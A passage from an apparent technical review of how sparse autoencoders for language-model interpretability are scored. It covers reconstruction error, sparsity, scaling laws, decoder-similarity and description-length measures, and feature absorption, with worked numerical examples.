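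JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. There were fewer than 80 of them in a dictionary of 131,000, but the researchers thought it plausible that Gated SAEs were close to the best trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity possible without them. If so, part of JumpReLU's advantage in reconstruction came from these frequently firing latents.

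BatchTopK, the last of the four, improved on TopK at an average of 32 active latents on both language models. JumpReLU has no direct setting for L0, so researchers train SAEs with several penalty weights and pick those closest to the target. Bussmann and colleagues criticised the JumpReLU paper's use of this method, saying it had led to comparisons between SAEs with significantly different L0. A higher L0 lowers the error by itself, so such a mismatch can create an apparent small gain or hide a real one.

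On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower normalised MSE than JumpReLU at 16, 32 and 64 active latents, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at 16. Bussmann and colleagues called reconstruction loss and sparsity "the standard metrics" and did not test interpretability. They expected BatchTopK's latents to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are so similar. Interpretability had been the main result in 2023, but by the end of 2024 a paper could introduce a new design without measuring it.

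### Gao and colleagues' scaling laws

Normalised MSE is also smooth enough to extrapolate. Gao and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict error from the size of the SAE or the computation spent on it. They first trained each SAE only as far as was efficient for a given amount of computation. Each doubling of computation reduced the error by a constant proportion (a power law), although the smallest SAEs were off the trend.

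They also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving, which gives the best reconstruction the method can reach at each width. The number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 Small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the width, so doubling the width required about 1.5 times as many tokens. The largest learning rate that worked fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Gao and colleagues were unsure whether to expect an irreducible error, one that remains however wide the SAE becomes, but adding a constant for it substantially improved both fits. A possible explanation is that activations contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress.

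A third formula combines width with $k$, the number of active latents. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, the normalised MSE at convergence is

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The fit by Gao and colleagues gave these coefficients:

| Term | Coefficient | What it multiplies | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $\alpha$ | nothing (constant) | −0.50 |
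| First | $\beta_n$ | $\ln n$ | −0.017 |
| First | $\beta_k$ | $\ln k$ | 0.26 |
| First | $\gamma$ | $\ln k \,\ln n$ | −0.042 |
| Second | $\zeta$ | nothing (constant) | −1.32 |
| Second | $\eta$ | $\ln k$ | −0.085 |

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second does not contain $n$ and is the irreducible error.

Take $k = 32$, whose natural logarithm is 3.47, and a width of 131,072, whose logarithm is 11.78. The first exponent is

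$$-0.50 + 0.26(3.47) - 0.017(11.78) - 0.042(3.47)(11.78) \approx -1.51$$

which gives 0.22. The second exponent is −1.32 − 0.085 × 3.47 ≈ −1.61, which gives 0.20. The predicted error is therefore 0.42. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Active latents | 131,072 latents | 16.8 million latents | Limit at infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

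Making the dictionary 128 times wider at $k = 32$ reduces the error by less than a third, because the reducible part falls from 0.22 to 0.10 but the irreducible part stays at 0.20. Quadrupling the number of active latents is a much easier way to lower the error. At a width of 131,072, it has the same effect as making the dictionary about 19 times wider at $k = 32$.

The negative value of $\gamma$ means that extra width helps more when more latents are active. At $k = 32$ the reducible error falls as $n^{-0.16}$, and at $k = 128$ as $n^{-0.22}$. The formula applies only while $k$ is much smaller than the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number. The limits in the last column are extrapolated from a fitted curve, and a different curve might give different limits.

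Gao and colleagues warned against treating these laws like the scaling laws for language models. People use a language model for its predictions, so lower prediction error directly improves it. Researchers train an SAE for its latents and have little use for the reconstruction, since they already have the original activation, so Gao and colleagues called training for the lowest error per unit of computation "arguably unprincipled". They also pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE could reach zero error with one active latent and reveal nothing about the activations.

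### Use in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 comparisons influenced researchers who wanted to use SAEs rather than design them. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), which traces how a language model's internal representations change as it learns two languages, uses TopK SAEs, citing Gao and colleagues' findings that they are easier to train than ReLU SAEs and reconstruct better. The experimenters control the SAE through its width and $k$.

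*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies the same approach to a network that generates molecules. Its BatchTopK SAE has 1,024 latents, of which 64 are active on average, for 256-dimensional activations. Its only training objective is mean squared reconstruction error. The paper standardises the inputs. If this gives every dimension a variance of 1, the squared error averaged over dimensions is already the normalised MSE.

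The number of active latents in this SAE is a quarter of the number of dimensions, compared with about 4% in Bussmann and colleagues' SAE on GPT-2 Small (32 active latents for 768 dimensions). A higher proportion makes a low error easier to reach, so L0 relative to the size of the activation matters when comparing SAEs from different fields. The same caution applies to the near-perfect score of Sharma's SAE for an image classifier.

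Researchers still control L0 this way in 2026. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which looks for features that last over different lengths of text, uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains. After training, it replaces batch-wide selection with a fixed threshold, as Bussmann and colleagues did. The average number of active latents can then differ from $k$ on new text, so a paper that reports only the training value of $k$ doesn't give the exact L0 at which it measured the error.

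SAEs are now used for many tasks where reconstruction is not the goal. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work on removing knowledge from language models, strengthening their refusals, improving document retrieval and filtering training data. Reconstruction error may still help researchers working on these tasks notice a failed training run, but they can also measure success at the task directly.

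### The case for the score

A large error is a useful warning. If an SAE leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, its latents account for the activation incompletely at best, and a researcher who finds no latent for some property cannot conclude that the model doesn't represent it. Cunningham and colleagues used their own error in this way. But researchers can't tell from the size of the error what is missing. Some of the error may be noise, as Gao and colleagues suggested, and some may come from latents that fire on the right tokens with the wrong strength.

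Evidence also suggests that the score tracks more meaningful measures when researchers hold L0 fixed. Gao and colleagues varied only the width of their SAEs and found a clean power-law relationship between MSE and the damage to the language model's predictions. Within such a series, MSE could substitute for measuring that damage directly, which takes more compute. The relationship did not hold when they changed $k$ after training, and it differed between designs, with TopK SAEs doing less damage than the others at the same MSE.

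Better reconstruction sometimes came with better interpretability too. Gao and colleagues compared TopK and ReLU SAEs of equal width and similar L0. The TopK SAEs had lower error, and their latents were easier to describe using an automated method that represents each latent as a set of short token patterns. The TopK descriptions had more than 1.5 times the recall of the ReLU descriptions, meaning that they predicted a larger share of the occasions when a latent fired. Their precision, the share of predictions that were correct, was only slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times that of the ReLU descriptions.

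Wider SAEs tended to have lower error and to do better on three other tests by Gao and colleagues: whether single latents could detect 61 labelled properties, whether simple token patterns explained when latents fired, and whether removing a latent affected only a few of the model's possible next tokens. Raising $k$ also lowered the error, but its effects on these tests were mixed. Up to a point, latents became better at detecting the labelled properties and affected fewer possible next tokens, while token patterns explained their firing less well.

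## What the score hides about sparsity

The benefits of raising $k$ disappeared at high values. When Gao and colleagues let 512 latents fire at once on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, individual latents became worse at detecting the labelled properties, and removing one latent affected more of the possible next tokens. Many latents also fired on a large share of all text.

### Perfect reconstruction at both extremes

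An SAE can copy its input if enough latents may fire. Suppose it has two latents for each dimension of the activation vector, one pointing in the positive direction and one in the negative. One latent in each pair fires with the absolute value of that entry, and the decoder reconstructs the vector exactly. On GPT-2 Small this takes 1,536 latents, 768 of which fire on each token. The normalised MSE is 0, but the latents are only the vector's original entries split by sign, and researchers turned to SAEs to avoid working with those entries.

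If a paper reports the error without L0, readers cannot rule out such a dictionary. L0 makes the GPT-2 copy easy to spot, because using 768 active latents for 768 dimensions is not sparse. In smaller spaces, even L0 may not reveal a copy. The colour example needs four latents for a perfect copy, along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The mixture of red and green activates two of them, which is also the number of colours present.

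At the other extreme, the dictionary is extremely wide and only one latent fires per token. Gao and colleagues warn about an infinitely wide SAE, which has latents pointing in every direction. One of them already points along any given activation, so the SAE only needs to set the length. They add that in this limit a TopK SAE with their initialisation would be optimal before any training, so it could reach zero error without learning anything from the data.

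In two dimensions, if $n$ latents are evenly spaced around a circle, every activation is within $180/n$ degrees of the nearest one. Reconstructing an activation from that latent alone loses a share of its squared length equal to the squared sine of the angle between them. For activations spread evenly over all directions, the average loss is 5% with eight latents and 1.3% with 16. Each further doubling divides the loss by about four, even though the latents' directions have nothing to do with red, green or blue.

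Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the number of directions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so no real SAE comes near the limit. If we extrapolate the scaling formula for GPT-4 to $k = 1$, it gives a normalised MSE of 0.76 for an SAE with 131,072 latents, and doubling the width removes only about 1% of the reducible part. The formula also gives an irreducible error of 0.27 at $k = 1$, where the geometric argument gives zero, so the formula must fail at some width. The limit still matters for the sparsity-reconstruction frontier, because a design can move towards low error with few active latents by tiling the space more finely, without finding any structure in it.

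### Why wider dictionaries score better

A wider SAE can match any narrower one by leaving its extra latents inactive, so its lowest possible error at a given L0 is never higher. In practice it is usually lower, because a larger dictionary offers more combinations of active latents. With 32 latents active, a dictionary of 131,072 latents offers about $2^{426}$ combinations, and one of 16.8 million offers about $2^{650}$. The choice of combination can therefore carry up to 224 more bits of information about the activation, not counting the latents' strengths. Gao and colleagues call this a looser information bottleneck. It makes a low error easier to reach whether or not the new latents match features.

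Training an SAE on a narrower range of text has a similar effect to widening its dictionary, because the same number of latents has less to cover. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 activations from about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance at every L0 than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same capacity trained on general text. To interpret the error, a reader therefore needs to know the training data as well as L0 and width.

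Dead latents can make nominal width misleading too. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) compared TopK with the adaptive elastic net SAE, a new design that varies the L1 penalty from latent to latent and adds a small penalty on squared values. Both SAEs had 131,072 latents and took activations from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Target L0 | Design | Explained variance | Dead latents |
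|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | TopK | 0.505 | 88.0% |
| 32 | Adaptive elastic net | 0.199 | 55.4% |
| 128 | TopK | 0.656 | 80.3% |
| 128 | Adaptive elastic net | 0.469 | 39.3% |

TopK is far ahead on the frontier, but at an L0 of 32 it used fewer than 16,000 of its latents, and some of those pointed in almost exactly the same direction as another. A frontier plot shows neither problem. The comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage because Chaudhry and colleagues trained it without the loss term that Gao and colleagues use to keep latents alive. They also didn't test interpretability, so it is still unclear whether the dictionary that uses more of its latents is more useful.

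### Wrong strengths and missing features

With ReLU SAEs, the error also combines latents that activate too weakly with features that are missed entirely. Suppose a token contains four features at right angles to each other, each with strength 1. One SAE activates all four correct latents at half strength, for a squared error of 4 × 0.25 = 1. Another reconstructs three features exactly and misses the fourth, so its squared error is also 1. Doubling the first SAE's output would remove its error, but the second SAE has no latent for the fourth feature.

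The half-strength SAE is an extreme case of the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. To measure it, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ask which single number $\gamma$ all reconstructions should be divided by to make the squared error as low as possible. They call this number the relative reconstruction bias, and it has a simple formula:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

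Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. A $\gamma$ of 1 means no overall bias, and a $\gamma$ below 1 means shrinkage. The half-strength SAE and the SAE that missed a feature have identical errors but different values of $\gamma$. The half-strength SAE has a squared reconstruction length of 1 and a dot product with the input of 2, so its $\gamma$ is 0.5. For the SAE that missed a feature, both quantities are 3, so $\gamma$ is 1.

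Comparing the lengths of inputs and reconstructions is a simpler but less reliable test for shrinkage. The SAE with the missing feature also returns a vector that is too short, with a squared length of 3 instead of 4, although none of its values has shrunk. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that any unbiased but imperfect SAE returns vectors that are too short.

In their experiments on the small model GELU-1L, $\gamma$ was below 1 for ReLU SAEs and fell further as the penalty weight rose and L0 dropped, while for Gated SAEs it stayed close to 1. Points along a ReLU frontier therefore differ in the kind of error as well as the amount, with more shrinkage at the sparse end. More recently, Chaudhry and colleagues found that L1 SAEs on Pythia-70M lost up to about 25% of magnitude at an L0 near 22. If every value were 25% too small and nothing else were wrong, the squared error would be only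 0.25², or about 6%, of the squared length, so larger errors must have other causes.

Because $\gamma$ is a single number for the whole SAE, it can equal 1 even if some latents are too strong and others too weak. For a finer test, Gao and colleagues ran the encoder on an activation and recorded which latents fired. They then kept the decoder fixed and searched for the positive values of those latents that gave the lowest squared error. The drop in error is the part caused by wrong strengths, and the remaining error comes from the choice of latents and their directions.

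In the colour example, the test cannot reduce the error because it only adjusts latents that fired. The encoder fired only the red latent, at 1.5, for an input with red at 2 and green at 1. Since 1.5 is already the best value for red alone, the squared error stays at 0.75. If the green latent had also fired, even weakly, the search would have found the true strengths of 2 and 1 and reduced the error to zero.

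In ReLU SAEs, the search raised the latents' values on average, as expected if the L1 penalty had made them too small. In TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and raised and lowered values equally. Reconstruction improved noticeably for both designs, so the encoder set values imprecisely even without shrinkage. The search closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, which agrees with what Rajamanoharan and colleagues found when they corrected the values in a ReLU SAE without changing its directions.

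### How a low L0 rewards wrong directions

An SAE can learn the wrong directions even if it has no shrinkage, enough latents and an ideal encoder. Suppose two features, A and B, are at right angles and have strength 1 whenever they are present. A occurs alone on 10% of tokens, B alone on 10%, both together on 10%, and neither on 70%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token. It always chooses the latent and value that give the lowest reconstruction error, and its decoder has no offset.

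If the latents point exactly along A and B, the SAE reconstructs each feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, the activation is (1, 1), and the SAE can reproduce only one, which gives a squared error of 1. The mean squared error is 0.1 × 1 = 0.100. The variance of the activations is 0.32 (a mean squared length of 0.40, less 0.08 for the mean), so the normalised MSE is 0.31.

Now turn the second latent by an angle $\theta$ from B towards A. Its direction becomes $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$. On tokens with B alone, the SAE loses $\sin^2\theta$. On tokens with both features, the tilted latent is closer to (1, 1) than either true direction, and the error drops from 1 to $1 - \sin 2\theta$. The mean error is

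$$0.1\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2$, at about 32 degrees.

| Features present | Share of tokens | Error, true directions | Error, second latent tilted 32° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 0.276 |
| A and B | 10% | 1 | 0.106 |
| Neither | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over all tokens | | 0.100 | 0.038 |
| Normalised MSE | | 0.31 | 0.12 |

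The tilt reduces the error by more than 60%. Both SAEs have the same width and the same L0 of 0.3, so the worse dictionary has the lower error even when width and L0 are held fixed. A researcher who saw that the tilted latent fires on B, with or without A, might label it "B", but its decoder direction would add a good deal of A to every reconstruction.

Even a very small tilt helps, because for small angles the loss on tokens with B alone grows with the square of $\theta$, while the gain on tokens with both features grows in proportion to $\theta$. Training that started from the true directions would therefore move away from them immediately. Rarer co-occurrence makes the best tilt smaller but doesn't remove it. If both features occurred together on 1% of tokens, with B alone still on 10%, the best angle would be just under 6 degrees.

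Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove a general version for any number of features at right angles to each other. Their SAE uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder, has no offsets, and keeps the $K$ largest latents. Suppose latent $i$ starts at its true feature and tilts slightly, by an amount $\varepsilon$, towards feature $j$. The expected error $L$ then changes at the rate

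$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid E]$$

$E$ is the event that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but feature $j$'s latent is not among the $K$ that are kept, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. Strengths are positive, so the rate is negative whenever $E$ can happen, which it can if some inputs contain more than $K$ features. The true dictionary is then not a local minimum of the error, and gradient descent leads away from it. This effect needs only features that sometimes occur together, whereas feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over the direction of a more general feature, depends on one feature implying another.

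### Experiments on toy models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the idea on artificial activations. Their smallest model had five features at right angles, one of which was correlated with the other four. Each feature fired 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. When the researchers started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the correlated feature, which was negative if the correlation was negative. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two seldom occur together.

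The trained SAEs did not mix uncorrelated features. This is hard to reconcile with the proof, which requires only that features co-occur. The proof also predicts that a latent always tilts towards the other feature, so it doesn't explain the negative components. These differences may arise because the trained SAEs had offsets and the SAE in the proof has none. An offset can supply the average contribution of features left out by the sparsity limit. The benefit of tilting then depends on whether a missing feature is more or less common than average when the latent fires, which is what correlation measures.

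A larger model had 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on it with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. The one with an L0 of 18 mixed some features but still learned many correctly. Setting L0 to 5 affected every latent, with the worst effects on those for frequent features.

They then built an SAE from the true features, also limited it to an L0 of 5, and measured both SAEs on 100,000 samples. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and the one built from the true features had 4.88. Some of this gap may come from offsets, which the trained SAE could learn and the other lacked. The two-feature example shows that the ranking can reverse even without offsets.

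Mistakes from a low L0 also tend to persist. When L0 started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11 during training, the SAE still found the right features. When L0 started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. If the right L0 is unknown, it is safer to start too high and lower it than to start too low and raise it.

### Finding the right L0 in language models

For a language model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that needs no answer key. If many latents contain a share of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. They therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the SAE's $h$ latents:

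$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

The cosine similarity is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. In the two-feature example, $c_{dec}$ is 0 for the true dictionary and 0.53 for the tilted one, so picking the lower value gives the true dictionary, even though the tilted one has the lower normalised MSE. True features in superposition overlap, so their $c_{dec}$ is above zero (0.5 for the three colours). The measure is useful for comparing SAEs trained on the same activations with different L0s, but its absolute value means little.

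In the 50-feature model, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compressed the features into 40 dimensions. An SAE with only 25 latents did best at an L0 of 7.6, which is the L0 of the 25 most frequent features alone. The right L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as on the activations.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each. As an independent check, they used more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test whether a classifier can detect a labelled property from only a few latents. On Llama, $c_{dec}$ had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 but rose sharply at low L0. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where $c_{dec}$ began to rise.

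At layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU, which also did much better at probing when L0 was high. This may be because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some BatchTopK latents were firing too often and others too rarely, and a single threshold for all latents cannot correct both problems.

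These values are well above those in common use. Most public SAEs with a listed L0 on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, have an L0 below 100, and Bussmann and colleagues compared designs at 16, 32 and 64. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. Their evidence covers a few layers of two small models, and probing tests only properties that someone has labelled. They recommend $c_{dec}$ as one signal among several, more reliable for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the best value. Their attempt to adjust L0 automatically during training worked well in toy models but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models.

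They criticise frontier plots more harshly. They held the true dictionary of the 50-feature model fixed and varied its L0. At every L0 below 11, the trained SAEs had lower error than the true dictionary, including one with an L0 of 1 whose latents bore little resemblance to any feature. They argue that researchers who relied on these plots would reject a method that recovered a model's features perfectly.

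The argument is strongest against using the plots to judge a dictionary that was not obtained by minimising squared error. SAEs that do minimise it are all under the same pressure to mix features, and a frontier may still show which of them was better trained, but it cannot show which has mixed its features less. In the toy model, the trained SAEs lost their advantage once L0 reached the true value, so comparisons at a higher L0 are less likely to favour an SAE for mixing features. The published comparisons at 16 to 64 active latents may lie in the range where this risk is greatest.

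### Scoring an SAE by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a score that charges for width as well as for active latents. They imagine sending activations to a friend. The sender first transmits the active latents and their values for every token, then the decoder, which the friend uses to reconstruct the activations. The better SAE is the one that needs fewer bits for the same accuracy. An upper limit on the description length per token is

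$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $B$ is the number of bits used for each latent's value and $D$ is the width. Identifying one latent out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so doubling the width adds one bit for every active latent. The cost of the decoder is left out because the sender transmits it only once.

The formula penalises both of the degenerate cases above. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply it to GPT-2, with 7 bits per value:

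| Code | Active latents | Width | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Activation sent directly | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but they get this by multiplying the two terms in the bracket, which their formula adds. The typical SAE has the shortest description either way. They acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours the SAE, because it explains only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are exact. The comparison also favours the last row, because it leaves out the decoder. A dictionary with a separate entry for every text would be far larger than the data, and sending it would take up most of the bits.

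To choose between real SAEs, they set a tolerable reconstruction error, train several SAEs that meet it, and round the latents' values as coarsely as that error allows. They then replace the upper limit on bits with a more exact count, using each latent's entropy as the average number of bits needed to encode it. This average is lower for latents that fire rarely or predictably. They choose the SAE with the lowest total.

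They tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal error, the sparsest and widest had latents that looked like whole digits, close to memorised examples. The densest had latents that looked like small fragments or points. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, which could form part of several digits. Strokes are plausible features for digits, but this was judged by eye on simple images, and the result may not carry over to language models.

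Description length does not always select the true features either. In the example of A and B, an SAE could have a third latent for the combination, pointing halfway between them. It could then reconstruct every token perfectly with at most one latent active, for an L0 of 0.3. With only the two true latents, both must fire when both features are present, so L0 rises to 0.4. L0 is always lower with the extra latent. Description length, measured by entropy, is also slightly lower in this example, because the three latents take 1.41 bits per token and the two true latents take 1.44. If A and B each still occurred on 20% of tokens but independently, the two true latents would give the shorter description, at 1.44 bits against 1.51.

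Ayonrinde and colleagues regard this as a sensible rule for deciding when a combination deserves its own latent. If A and B often occur together, a separate latent for the pair shortens the description. But that latent is a mistake for a researcher who, like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, wants the directions from which the activations were built. Description length also does not measure whether people can understand each latent separately and combine the explanations by simple addition. Ayonrinde and colleagues add this as a requirement because a short code can be unreadable.

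The method also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training many SAEs to nearly the same error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that it cannot be used to pick L0 for a dictionary of a given width. Changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error, so the description lengths are no longer comparable.

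## What the score hides about the separation of features

In the example of A and B, a dictionary with an extra latent for the pair could reconstruct every token perfectly, and so could a dictionary with latents only for A and B. Squared error cannot choose between them, because it compares the activation only with the decoder's output:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \Big\lVert x - b_{dec} - \sum_i f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

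Normalised MSE depends on the latents only through the sum of their contributions. Suppose the activation is (1, 1). An SAE can build it from (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at strength 1, or from a single latent along (0.71, 0.71) at strength 1.41. It can also combine (1, 0) at strength 0.5 with a latent along (0.45, 0.89) at strength 1.12. All three have zero error, so every version of normalised MSE scores them the same. The sparsity rule distinguishes between them by favouring the one with the fewest or weakest latents.

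### Splitting, absorption, composition and hedging

Feature splitting happens when a wider SAE replaces a general latent with several specific ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that becomes separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each new latent is easy to interpret, but none represents punctuation in general. The general punctuation direction remains only as a component of the specific latents' directions.

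In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs that more specific latents cover. The same paper shows this in SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

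Feature composition merges independent features into one latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two to represent a blue square, while an SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The orange latent in the earlier colour example was also a composed latent.

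Feature hedging happens when an SAE is too narrow to give every feature a latent. A latent for one feature then picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

| Pattern | Relation between the features | Worse in SAEs that are | What the SAE gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | General and specific | Wider | Fewer active latents |
| Absorption | General and specific | Wider | Fewer active latents |
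| Composition | Independent | Wider | Fewer active latents |
| Hedging | Correlated, or general and specific | Narrower | Lower squared error |

### Two dictionaries with no error

Let $p$ be a general feature, such as "punctuation mark", and $c$ a specific one, such as "comma". Their directions are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when present. $p$ occurs alone on 20% of tokens and with $c$ on 5%. The other 75% contain neither, so $c$ never occurs without $p$.

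One SAE has a latent for each feature. Another keeps the $p$ latent but replaces the $c$ latent with one that points halfway between $p$ and $c$. With all offsets at zero, these weights reconstruct every token exactly:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Value on $p$ alone | Value on $p$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionary: general | $p$ | $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| Separate dictionary: specific | $c$ | $c$ | 0 | 1 |
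| Absorbing dictionary: general | $p - c$ | $p$ | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbing dictionary: merged | $\sqrt{2}\,c$ | $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | √2 |

On a comma, the absorbing dictionary's general latent computes 1 − 1 = 0 and does not fire. The merged latent fires at √2 and reconstructs $p + c$ by itself. The separate dictionary has an L0 of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, and the absorbing one has an L0 of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Both have a normalised MSE of 0, so the absorbing dictionary looks better on a plot of error against L0. But its general latent does not fire on commas, which are a fifth of the tokens that contain $p$, and a researcher who labelled it "punctuation" would wrongly expect it to fire on them.

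If both SAEs must have an L0 of 0.25, the separate dictionary has to drop one of its two latents on every comma, which gives a squared error of 1 on 5% of tokens. The activations have a variance of 0.235, so the separate dictionary's normalised MSE is 0.21, while the absorbing dictionary's is still 0.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves a graded version of this result. The proof gives the general latent the encoder weights $p - \delta c$ and adds $\delta p$ to the specific latent's decoder direction. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, but the sum of the latents' values falls as $\delta$ rises, so the L1 penalty pushes the SAE towards full absorption. In the punctuation example, the average sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Part of this drop occurs because the proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1. With its length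 fixed at 1, the sum falls only to 0.27, which still favours absorption. L0 stays at 0.30 until absorption is complete, since a general latent that fires weakly still counts as active.

They also trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features, one of which occurred on 25% of tokens and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, as commas do with punctuation, the SAE learned the absorbing dictionary, although it had enough latents for every feature to have its own. A BatchTopK SAE trained on a slightly larger set of features also absorbed, so the L1 penalty is not the only cause. When the number of active latents is limited, a latent saved on one feature can be used to reconstruct another.

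Absorption was less complete when the general feature varied in strength. A merged latent fixes the ratio between the two features, so the general latent supplies any remainder. With both features at strength 1, the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1, and when the general feature dropped to 0.75, the general latent did not fire. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate the general latent most strongly would see nothing wrong.

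### Absorption in language models

To find absorption in a real model, researchers need a general property whose correct value they know for every token. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. They also trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) for each letter on the activations at the word itself. Each probe shows whether the activation contains information about its letter, and researchers can then compare the SAE's latents with the probe.

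In one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, a latent appeared to represent "starts with S". It fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's similarity to the "starts with S" probe direction was only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

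Chanin and colleagues then set latents to zero one at a time and measured the effect on the model's preference for the letter S. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, zeroing the remainder had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" component on this word, even though the SAE treated the word as an exception.

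They turned this case into an absorption rate with the following steps:

1. Find the latent, or small group of latents, that best detects a letter. A latent joins the group if it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer on those words.
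4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest contribution leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

This measure probably underestimates absorption. It misses cases where several latents share the general direction, and cases of partial absorption, where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the spelling information from the word to the position where it gives its answer. Finally, it tests only one kind of property, a word's first letter, which was chosen because it is easy to check.

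Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number of L1 and TopK SAEs on other models. Absorption was higher in SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with about 16,000, and it increased as L0 fell. Widening an SAE lowers normalised MSE but raises absorption, while reducing L0 at a fixed width raises both, so normalised MSE cannot indicate how much absorption an SAE has.

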